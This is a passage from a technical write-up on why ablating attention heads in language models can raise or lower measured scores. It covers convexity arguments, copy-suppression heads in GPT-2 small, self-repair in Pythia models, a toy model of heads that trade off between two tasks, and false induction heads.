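where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to token $k$. This is the variance of the component's contributions across tokens, and a variance is never negative. The curve is therefore convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and an average of convex curves is also convex. A convex curve never drops below its tangent, so following the tangent at $\alpha = 1$ back to $\alpha = 0$ gives

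$$L(0) \geq L(1) - L'(1).$$

At a stationary point $L'(1) = 0$, so $L(0) \geq L(1)$, and removal can't lower the training loss. It raises the loss unless the component always adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the prediction. The argument also covers removing several such components at once, because the logits still change linearly.

Suppose a set of prompts has two possible answers, A and B. One head always puts A's logit ahead by 1, and nothing else in the network favours either answer, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. If A is correct on 73% of the prompts, the head has exactly the right strength. The average loss is 0.58 with the head and 0.69 without it. But on the 27% of prompts where B is correct, removing the head lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.69. A test made up of only those prompts would show a large gain from removing the head, even though training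 had given it the best strength for the full set.

Weight decay strengthens the result. Developers often add a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. At a stationary point the loss has to pull back equally hard, so its gradient is $-\lambda w$ and the slope is $L'(1) = -\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. Putting this into the tangent inequality gives

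$$L(0) \geq L(1) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and output weights whose squares add up to 50, removal must raise the loss by at least 0.005. Many language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size $s_i$ but doesn't rescale the decay. Where the rescaled gradient and the decay balance, the same derivation gives a minimum rise of $\lambda \sum_i s_i w_i^2$, which is also positive.

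In a standard transformer, only the neurons in the last layer act purely on the logits. Every head has at least one MLP layer after it. But a head can come close. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in the second-to-last attention layer of GPT-2 small and found that most of its effect on the loss ran straight to the logits. Removing it raised the loss on text like GPT-2's training data by roughly 0.01, from about 3.03, as the convexity result would predict. (They used mean ablation. The proof covers that too if the layer also adds a trained constant to its output, as GPT-2's layers do.)

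Holding the normalisation fixed is also an approximation, because turning a component down changes the divisor. Training brings the slope to zero with that change included, so the slope with the divisor held fixed may be slightly off zero.

### How a gain can still occur

Removing a component may improve a measured score for any of four reasons: the test measures something other than training loss, the weights are not at a stationary point, the component acts through later layers, or the gain is sampling noise. Retesting on new questions can show whether the gain is noise.

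A mismatch between the test and the training objective is the most ordinary reason, and it requires no flaw in training at all. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it can happen in a simplified attention model at the global optimum of its joint objective, where no setting of the weights has a lower loss. A much older case comes from *Optimal Brain Damage*. Le Cun and colleagues cut an entire layer out of a digit-reading network with 10,000 weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. They concluded that squared error was not the best objective for the task. (They don't say whether they retrained the network after the cut.)

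In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a modern example, removing a control set of four heads from a transformer raised its loss on new text from 1.706 to 1.802. It also raised accuracy on an unfamiliar version of a probe task from 22% to 34%. On the probe alone, those heads would seem harmful. Every other removal in the comparison also raised the loss, to between 1.712 for the least important head and 3.963 for all sixteen heads in the layer.

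Real networks may also never reach a stationary point. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier and a language model until the loss levelled off, and found that the gradient stayed well away from zero. Tripling the length of one run of the classifier made no difference. They suggest that the weights keep bouncing around instead of settling. Gradient descent on the toy loss $(w-3)^2$ does this if the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 1. The weight keeps jumping between 0 and 6, and the gradient alternates between −6 and 6, while the loss stays at 9.

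Weight decay can even rule out a stationary point. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) points out that this happens when the overall size of a group of weights has no effect on the loss, which is common in networks with normalisation steps. Decay keeps shrinking those weights and the gradient of the loss does not counteract it, so they could stop changing only at zero.

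Bouncing weights don't leave much room for gains, though, because the gradients largely cancel over time. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, worked out what remains. Networks usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of the training data. If the step size $\eta$ is fixed and the weights have reached a steady pattern of fluctuation, then the slope at $\alpha = 1$ averages

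$$\left\langle \sum_i w_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} \right\rangle = \frac{\eta}{2} \left\langle \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f_B}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 \right\rangle,$$

where $f$ is the training objective including any weight decay, $f_B$ is the same objective on one batch, and the angle brackets denote averages over time. The right-hand side is positive, so random batches leave a component slightly too strong on average. With a step size of 0.001 and squared gradients that add up to 0.1, the average slope would be 0.00005.

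The tangent inequality holds at any setting of the weights, stationary or not, and rearranging it gives $L(1) - L(0) \leq L'(1)$. So for a component that acts directly on the logits, removal can't lower the training loss by more than the slope at $\alpha = 1$. In the example, this limit would be 0.00005 on average, far too little to notice. Yaida checked the formula on small image classifiers. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to language models, which usually train with other optimisers and a shrinking step size. A large positive slope would suggest that training was still shrinking the component when training stopped, and that longer training might have brought the same gain.

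### Gains behind a barrier

A component that acts through later layers can be harmful even at a local minimum of the training loss. Suppose a head's output pushes the model toward wrong predictions, and a later neuron partly corrects this error, but only when the output is above 80% of its usual strength. Turning the head down a little switches off the correction but leaves most of the error, so the loss rises. Removing the head eliminates the error entirely, so the loss falls below its original value.

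For a curve with this shape, suppose the slope of the training loss is

$$L'(\alpha) = \alpha(\alpha - 1)(\alpha - 0.8).$$

The slope is zero at $\alpha = 1$ and the curvature there is 0.2, so the intact head is at a local minimum. Integrating the slope gives the loss at every other setting:

| Dial setting $\alpha$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in training loss | 0 | +0.0006 | +0.0012 | −0.0032 | −0.0180 | −0.0384 | −0.0500 |

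Removing the head lowers the loss by 0.05, but as the head is scaled down, the loss first rises by 0.0012. It falls below its starting value only once the head is at about 69% of its strength. The estimate from *Optimal Brain Damage*, half the curvature times the squared distance, is an increase of 0.1. That would be correct if the curve were quadratic, but here even the sign is wrong.

Such a low barrier might not keep a real head in place. Turning the dial moves the weights along one straight line, while gradient descent can change all the weights at once and may find a way around the barrier. The loss would therefore have to rise by at most the height of the barrier on the dial, and a better route might avoid any rise. Noise from random batches could also carry the weights across the barrier. But training isn't guaranteed to find such a route before it ends.

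Some evidence suggests that the loss of language models has barriers along straight lines. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, trained GPT-2 and compared its gradient at many points with the direction of the final weights from an earlier run. If the loss were convex, moving straight towards better weights would lower it from the start. Over the GPT-2 run as a whole, a small move in that direction would have raised the loss, even though the final weights were better. BERT didn't show this pattern. Tran and colleagues also found that the loss looked convex between one training step of GPT-2 and the next, so a curve can look convex up close and still have a barrier further along. However, their lines run between whole sets of weights, and the loss may behave quite differently along the line that removes a single head.

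### Measurements that separate the explanations

Three measurements would help a lot to explain any particular gain. The first is the slope of the loss at $\alpha = 1$, which takes little compute because one gradient pass over the data gives it for every component. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value of the slope on each example so that positive and negative slopes wouldn't cancel. Finding out whether training was still shrinking a head requires letting them cancel, because the training loss is also an average over examples.

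Measuring the whole curve takes more work because the model has to process the data again at each dial setting. Ten or so settings should reveal a barrier like the one above. Finally, the ablation gain on training data shows whether removal improves the quantity training was meant to improve. Training text is plentiful, so sampling noise is a small problem here. If removing a head typically changes the loss on individual tokens by 0.2, averaging over a million tokens gives a standard error of about 0.0002, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are related.

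| Reason for the gain on a test | Training loss after removal | Slope at $\alpha = 1$ | Curve from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test differs from the training objective | Higher | About zero, or negative with weight decay | Ends above its starting point |
| Training hadn't settled | Lower | Positive | Falls from the start |
| Barrier created by later layers | Lower | About zero, or negative with weight decay | Rises, then falls below its starting point |
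| Sampling noise | Usually unchanged or higher | Usually about zero | Usually flat or rising |

A test mismatch and sampling noise can produce similar gains in these measurements, but only the gain from a mismatch persists on fresh test questions. A curve that starts flat and then falls without rising would suggest a stationary point that isn't a minimum.

Published measurements cover only parts of this table. Removing the head in GPT-2 small or the heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* raised the loss on ordinary text. The language-modelling gains in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* have not yet been tested on fresh text. Nam and colleagues came closest to measuring the curve, because their gates are continuously adjustable. But they fitted the gates to particular tasks, so a closed gate shows that a head interferes with a task, but not whether it raises the training loss. Fitting the same gates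 to a large sample of pretraining text would test that directly, although gradient descent from fully open gates could still get stuck where closing a gate further would raise the loss before lowering it.

The search in SmolLM3 has already narrowed the candidates to a few heads. Nguyen and colleagues report how removing these heads changes accuracy, but not how it changes the loss on text like the model's training data. If removal raises that loss, the arithmetic gain is a side effect of training on many things at once. If removal lowers it, training missed an improvement, and the slope and the curve would help explain why.

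## Heads that lower the score of correct answers yet reduce the average error

Some attention heads lower a language model's confidence in the correct answers on a test. Removing them raises those answers' scores but also raises the average loss on ordinary text. Researchers call them negative heads, meaning that they mainly lower the model's confidence in particular tokens. They are a well-studied case of a mismatch between a test and the training objective.

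### Two heads that push against the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. This task is usually called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong name on 99.3% of prompts, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56.

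Three heads, the name movers, supply much of this lead by attending to the right name and copying it. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the same name and lower its logit. (L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero.) They do this to names in general. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would write after attending to a given name, that name was among the five most strongly lowered tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

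To measure the effect of removing these heads, Wang and colleagues used a model in which only 26 heads worked normally. They replaced the outputs of all the remaining heads with averages.

| Heads removed from the stripped-down model | Lead of the right name | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | – |
| L11H10 | 3.13 | +0.03 |
| L10H7 | 3.27 | +0.17 |
| Both | 4.07 | +0.97 |

Removing both heads gained far more than the two single removals combined. L11H10 subtracted only 0.03 from the lead when L10H7 was in place, but 0.80 when L10H7 was removed, which made up for most of the missing suppression. A search that removed one head at a time would have found almost nothing, as with filters A and B in the image classifier example.

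Heads that do something similar on repeated text were already known. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, looks at what followed it, and predicts the same continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reported heads that lower the score of that continuation, now known as anti-induction heads. If the text is a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, the repeated continuation is always right, so these heads always push against the right answer. (False induction heads, a subject of the next section, copy wrong answers from a prompt instead of suppressing right ones.)

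McDougall and colleagues suspected that both behaviours came from one mechanism. They scored heads from several model families by how much each directly lowered the correct token's logit on each test. Among heads with positive scores on both tests, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 scored highest on both. In both tests, earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, so the head needs no information about indirect objects or random sequences.

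### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues call the mechanism copy suppression. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war", the right continuation. In the sentence about Mary and John, the copied word is the right answer, and the head lowers its logit too.

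Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For each token in the model's vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

To find out what the head attends to, they calculated which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention if the model were predicting a given token. In 95.7% of cases, it was the predicted token itself. A head that attended to tokens similar to the current one might produce the same result, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. They therefore repeated the calculation with the model's representation of a token it was reading rather than one it was predicting. The match was much worse,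 so the head does seem to respond to predictions.

Ordinary web text is messier than these single-token cases. In 78% of the cases where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. Sometimes the head lowered the score of a closely related word most, such as "prison" when the earlier word was "prisons".

To estimate how much of the head's work is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues cut the head down to that mechanism alone. They kept what it copied from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and averaged away the rest. From what remained they kept only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions (the KL divergence). The share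 explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{cut down}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

where $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the distance when the head's direct effect is missing altogether. If removal moved the predictions by 0.100 and cutting the head down moved them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9%.

The separate steps of this procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many heads that are not negative heads, so a high share isn't specific to copy suppression. In a stricter test, the head's attention to a token could depend only on how strongly the model was predicting that token. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after the researchers included related words and fitted adjustments for each token. Copy suppression describes most of what L10H7 does, but the head's attention depends on more than how strongly the model predicts a token.

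Removing L10H7 raised GPT-2 small's loss by roughly 0.01, as described in the previous section, but the head's benefit is unevenly spread. Half of its reduction in loss came from the 5% of predictions it affected most, and about 80% of a sample of these were cases of copy suppression. The head made almost as many predictions worse as it made better. L8H10, another negative head in the same model, has a harmful direct effect on most tokens but is still beneficial on average. How often a head does harm is therefore a poor guide to whether removing it would improve the network.

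### Why lowering a right answer can pay

Suppose earlier heads copy a word from the text and give it a logit lead of 3 over the only alternative, so the model assigns it a probability of 0.95. If the word is right only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident. A later head that subtracts 1.61 from the lead lowers the probability to 0.80.

| Amount the head subtracts | Probability of the copied word | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
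|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.31 | 0.55 |
| 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the head subtracts 1.61, it raises the loss by 0.17 in each of four cases out of five and lowers it by 1.44 in the remaining case. The average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

In general, if the copied word is right with probability $q$ and has a lead of $z$, the average loss is

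$$\ln(1 + e^{-z}) + (1-q)\,z.$$

The slope of this expression is zero when $1/(1+e^{-z}) = q$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency, as it does in a well-calibrated model. The best amount to subtract from an initial lead of 3 is $3 - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. That is 0.06 if the copied word is right 95% of the time, 1.61 if it is right 80% of the time, and 2.59 if it is right 60% of the time. The head can still help if it subtracts a different amount. In the 80% case, subtracting anything up to about 2.8 gives a lower loss than subtracting nothing.

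The test with Mary and John contains only sentences in which the copied name is right, and removing the suppressing head always looks like an improvement on such a test. The convexity result in the previous section implies that the head can still have exactly the strength that minimises the overall loss.

Removing the head changes no answers as long as the head subtracts less than 3 from the copied word's score, because the copied word stays in first place either way. On the indirect object task, L10H7 and L11H10 don't lower the right name enough to change the model's top prediction. Suppression affects accuracy only where the lead is small or copying is usually wrong. If the copied word were right 40% of the time, the best subtraction would be 3.41, which puts the rival first. Removing the head would then improve accuracy on a test made up of the cases where the copied word is right. SmolLM3's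 13-point gain in arithmetic would need many questions of that sort, so overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain it.

Training may produce a later head that corrects excessive copying, rather than simply weaken the copying heads, because the number of active copying heads can vary. In the example above, a lead of 1.39 from the start would work just as well. But several heads may copy the same word from the same evidence. Suppose each adds a lead of 1.39, which is right when only one is active. When three are active, the lead is 4.16 and the probability is 0.98, although the word is still right only 80% of the time. Shrinking each head's contribution to a third would correct this but leave the probability at only 0.61 when one head is active. A later head that responds to the combined prediction can subtract a lot when three heads are active and little when only one is. This is a conjecture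 about real models, but it fits the finding that L10H7's attention depends on what the model is already predicting.

### How suppression distorts other ablations

Copy suppression is also one source of self-repair, in which a model partly compensates for the removal of a head. L10H7 lowers the logits of words that earlier heads have copied. If researchers remove those heads, L10H7 has less to suppress, and part of the lost lead comes back.

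Wang and colleagues came across self-repair when they removed all the name movers at once and the right name's lead fell by only 5%. McDougall and colleagues later worked out which components had made up the difference. For each component $c$ after the name movers, they measured its direct contribution to the lead before the removal, $x_c$, and afterwards, $y_c$. Its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

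L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. Backup heads, a different kind, supplied much of the rest. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, but when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

Rushing and Nanda found other sources of self-repair on ordinary text. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally erase some of what a head has written, and so have less to erase when the head is removed.

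Self-repair usually makes a useful head look dispensable, but it can also make one look harmful. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed heads that copy the right name in six models from Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed enough of these heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the experiment while holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond.

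| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in the right name's lead | Change when later heads could not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | −0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | −0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | −1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | −0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing heads that supported the right name increased that name's lead because later heads overcompensated. In Pythia-1B, a gain of 0.13 remained when Gupta and colleagues held only the backup heads fixed, so most of the overcompensation came from weaker suppression.

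A positive ablation gain therefore doesn't prove that the removed component was harmful. It may have been useful, and later components may have responded too strongly to its absence. The same could be true of the heads that Nguyen and colleagues removed from SmolLM3. The comparison is loose, though, because Pythia-2.8B is about the same size as SmolLM3 and showed no such gain, and finding names in a sentence is very different from arithmetic. Holding later heads at their normal outputs would be a good way to check.

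Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and so rewards spare capacity. But the Pythia models, trained without dropout, have both self-repair and copy suppression, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for either.

### Why training produces negative heads

A head's usefulness in the finished model doesn't show why it formed. McDougall and colleagues speculate that negative heads might form to reduce overconfidence, to correct naive copying by earlier heads, or to cancel a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output.

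Their measurements of calibration fit the first idea. They calculated each head's direct effect on how spread out the model's predictions are, and on how far its probabilities exceed the frequency with which its predictions come true. Most heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident. L10H7 stood out in the opposite direction on both measures, and the other negative heads showed the same tendency. (One sentence in the paper has the direction reversed. It implies that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident. The accompanying figure shows the head reducing overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident, and the sentence is probably a slip.)

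The improvement in calibration is weak evidence about why the head first formed. As McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, suppressing words that earlier heads copied too strongly would improve calibration whatever the reason.

The second theory is that early heads may learn to copy words rather indiscriminately, because a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely than usual to appear again. Later heads may then learn to correct this copying. McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the theory by checking whether suppression emerges along with copying in models saved partway through training.

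Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training. Early on, all three models went through a phase of preferring the wrong name on the indirect object task. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. Its loss on general text fell steadily throughout that phase.

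A group of copying heads was partly responsible. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.80. Dahiya and Blondin also tracked the head that would later lower the wrong name's score the most. At this stage it gave that name's second appearance less than 1% of its attention, but this rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. When they copied the head's final weights into the early model, the model's accuracy rose from 32% to 69%.

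In these models, copying developed first and suppression later corrected it, as the naive-copying theory predicts. But this order doesn't prove that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might explain the order, and that testing this would require changing how copying develops and seeing whether suppression changes too. The head they followed also lowers the wrong name's score, so it is useful on this task. They chose it only for its effect on this task, and it may not behave like L10H7 on ordinary text.

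The third theory is that negative heads counteract a side effect of GPT-2 small using the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Each token's representation stays in the running sum, and scoring it with that matrix tends to make the model predict that the token will immediately repeat. The theory can't explain the negative heads in Pythia, which uses separate matrices, although those heads are weaker. The strongest ones McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and similar models from Stanford, all of which use one matrix for both purposes. Sharing a matrix might therefore strengthen negative heads without being necessary for them.

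McDougall and colleagues lowered GPT-2 small's loss by subtracting the representations of the input tokens from the running sum after the first layer had used them. The average loss across 3,000 web documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044. The gain is tiny, but with about 3 million tokens it is unlikely to be chance. The documents came from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so the measurement is close to the training loss.

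Gradient descent may miss this gain because the weights are shared. At a stationary point, training has balanced the strength of any component that has its own output weights. Here the same weights also supply the first layer's input and score the output tokens, so their total gradient can be zero even if one use pushes the loss up and another pushes it down. Reducing only the harmful use would require a separate set of weights, which the model doesn't have. The shared matrix is only a possible cause of the gain, because subtracting the representations also removes any constant part and changes the final normalisation.

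### Suppression in larger models

Copy suppression seems to weaken in larger models. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the suppressing heads in an intact model reduce the right name's lead on the indirect object task. The reduction was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or 25% of the final lead, and 0.2 logits in Pythia-12B, or 5%. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small with about 1.5 billion parameters, was in between at 0.41 logits, or 9%.

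Gupta and colleagues also tracked how the prediction develops by applying the model's output step to the running sum after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it peaked at the end. They suggest that small models overshoot and later heads correct the excess, whereas large models produce a better-sized lead from the start. In four Pythia models followed through training, suppression broadly grew and shrank along with the overshoot. This adds a little support for the naive-copying theory, but it is a correlation, and the measured size of the overshoot depends on the method used to read the intermediate predictions.

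The decline may also have occurred because larger models spread suppression over more heads, so that the top two account for less of it. For this comparison, Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressing heads in every model, although Pythia-12B has almost four times as many heads as Pythia-410M. McDougall and colleagues found signs of such spreading in Llama-2. On ordinary web text, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions contained copy-suppressing heads, but each had a much smaller effect than the strongest heads in small models. On the indirect object task, the heads that raised the right name were no longer clearly separate from those that lowered it.

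The name sentences also can't show whether a model suppresses copying less overall or just more selectively. Copying is always right in these sentences, so a model that had learned to suppress only bad copies would leave the right name alone and still suppress heavily elsewhere. Removing all of a large model's copy-suppressing heads together and measuring the loss on ordinary text would give a much better idea of how much the model still depends on them.

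## Heads that help one task and harm another

Copy suppression raises the loss on some predictions and lowers it on others, and training can produce a similar tradeoff between whole tasks. If two tasks need different things from the same part of the input, and the network can treat that part in only one way, the setting with the lowest total loss is a compromise that suits neither task. A head that implements this compromise then harms performance on one of them. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent can produce such heads in a small attention model, and other researchers have found heads in trained language models that behave similarly.

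### Two tasks that share a feature

The small model reads three numbers and predicts a fourth. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be independent random variables, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. On task A, the input is $(U, V, 0)$ and the right answer is $bV$. On task B, the input is $(U, 0, W)$ and the right answer is $aU + cW$. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive, and half of the training examples come from each task. $U$ appears in both inputs but affects the right answer only on task B.

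The model has one attention layer with three heads. For each of the three input numbers, a head divides its attention between a positive and a negative entry in a fixed memory, and the value of the input shifts attention from one to the other. The algebra simplifies nicely, and head $h$ ends up multiplying input $x_j$ by

$$c_{hj} = o_{hj} v_{hj} \tanh(q_{hj} k_{hj}),$$

where $q$ and $k$ control how strongly the input steers the attention, and $v$ and $o$ control what the head copies and writes out. (The function tanh is roughly equal to its argument near zero and levels off at 1 and −1.) Adding up the heads gives the prediction $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $w_j$ is the sum of the three heads' coefficients for input $j$.

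The average squared error on each task, called its risk, is

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2.$$

The joint objective is a quarter of $R_A + R_B$. Only task A depends on $w_1$ and only task B depends on $w_2$, so training can set them to exactly $b$ and $c$. But both tasks depend on $w_0$. Task A's risk is lowest at $w_0 = 0$ and task B's at $w_0 = a$. Their sum is lowest at $w_0 = a/2$.

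With $a = 2$, the best coefficient is therefore 1, and each task has a risk of 1. Suppose a single head supplies this coefficient and does nothing else.

| The head's output | Coefficient of $U$ | Risk on task A | Risk on task B | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Doubled | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the head makes the model perfect at task A, but it quadruples the risk on task B and doubles the joint objective, so the head helps the model overall. The intact model was at the global minimum of that objective, so more training would not have produced the gain on task A. Turning the head down slightly lowers task A's risk at the same rate as it raises task B's, so the slope of the joint objective is zero, as it must be at a stationary point.

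Real training data rarely contain two tasks in equal amounts. If task A makes up a share $p$ of the examples, the best coefficient is $(1-p)a$. With $a = 2$ and $p$ = 1%, that is 1.98, which gives task A a risk of 3.92 and task B a risk of 0.0004. The rare task therefore suffers nearly all of the harm from the compromise and would gain the most from removing the head. Arithmetic may well be such a task for SmolLM3.

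### Why one head ends up with the shared feature

The joint objective determines the sum of the heads' coefficients but not how the heads divide it, and the division matters for removal. Suppose $b = 3$ and each head carries a third of every coefficient. Removing one head would leave $w_0 = 2/3$ and $w_1 = 2$, and task A's risk would rise from 1 to 1.44. (With $b = 1$ it would fall to 0.56, so a gain doesn't strictly require one head to carry $U$ alone.)

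Nguyen and colleagues show that gradient descent from small random weights puts each feature almost entirely in one head. While the weights are small, a head's coefficient is roughly the product of four weights, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other three. Tiny weights therefore grow extremely slowly, and a head that starts with slightly larger weights grows faster than the others.

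In the simplest case, all four of a head's weights start at the same value $u_0$. They then grow according to $du/ds = u^3$, where $s$ is a clock that advances at each training step in proportion to the error still left in the coefficient. The solution is

$$u(s) = \frac{u_0}{\sqrt{1 - 2u_0^2 s}},$$

which shoots up as $s$ approaches $1/(2u_0^2)$. For a head whose weights start at 0.02, this happens near $s = 1{,}250$. For one that starts at 0.01, it would happen near $s = 5{,}000$. When the first head takes off, the second head's weights have only reached 0.0115. The first head then supplies the whole coefficient, the error shrinks to zero and the clock stops. The second head never catches up, and its share of the coefficient stays at about 0.00000002.

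Real starting weights vary in size and sign. If the product of a head's four weights starts out negative, the head initially pushes the coefficient the wrong way. Gradient descent shrinks the weights until the smallest one crosses zero and changes sign. The weights start to grow only after that, so the head takes off later. Nguyen and colleagues derive the take-off time for both cases and show that ties between heads have probability zero. They also prove that ordinary gradient descent follows the same course if the step size and the starting weights are small enough. If the starting weights have a typical size of $\alpha$, the coefficients of the heads that don't take off first stay below a constant times $\alpha^4$, so halving the starting weights reduces that limit sixteenfold.

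Each head is equally likely to be the first to learn any given feature, and the outcomes for the three features are independent. The probability that the head carrying $U$ carries neither $V$ nor $W$ is therefore $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. In that case, removing it has the effects in the table, apart from tiny corrections.

This figure understates how often a removal helps task A. If the head that carries $U$ also carries $W$, removing it still brings task A's risk to zero, because $W$ plays no part in task A, but it does more damage to task B. Task A gets the full gain whenever $U$ and $V$ end up in different heads, which has a probability of 2/3.

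### How far the model resembles a real one

The proof depends on strong simplifications. The input is already separated into three features, the heads can't mix them, the starting weights are tiny, and every gradient is an exact average over noiseless data. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they have established one possible mechanism, which may not explain the gains they measured in real language models.

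The small model also can't use information that distinguishes the tasks. The third number is always 0 on task A and never 0 on task B, so a more flexible model could use $U$ only when that number isn't 0 and solve both tasks perfectly. A language model can presumably distinguish a sum from a recipe, so a conflict between those tasks would need another cause. The model may lack the capacity to handle them separately, or it may not have learned to do so in training. In other cases, the prompt doesn't make clear which behaviour the user wants.

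If a head is a compromise of this kind, turning it down slightly should lower the loss on the task that gains from its removal and raise the loss on the rest of the training text. The two effects should roughly cancel when each is weighted by its share of the training data. Measuring both effects for SmolLM3's heads would take little compute and would test whether the theory applies to them.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

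When a prompt contains mistakes, it is unclear whether the model should copy them or answer correctly. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new case. The labels were all right in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, where every positive sentence might be labelled "negative". With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by about 28 points compared with right ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had used, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop.

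Halawi and colleagues also read off the model's prediction after each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for prompts with correct and incorrect labels until about layer 13. After that, it tended to rise further with correct labels and fall with incorrect ones, a pattern they call overthinking. They then zeroed all the attention heads in the later layers (the last 12 of 28 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

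| Model | Wrong labels, intact | Wrong labels, late heads removed | Right labels, intact | Right labels, late heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-J's gain of 10 points is much too large to be chance, GPT-2 XL's is borderline, and GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, shows no gain. The losses with right labels are small enough to be chance. Removing GPT-J's late MLP layers instead of attention heads left accuracy with wrong labels at 38.0%, so the attention heads cause most of the harm.

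To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for a variant of the induction head that they call a false induction head. When the new case is a vegetable, such a head attends to the labels of earlier vegetables and raises the score of those labels, even if they are wrong. They rated each head by its attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the new case, minus its average attention per class to the other labels. A head that attends to all labels equally is rated zero if the classes are equally common.

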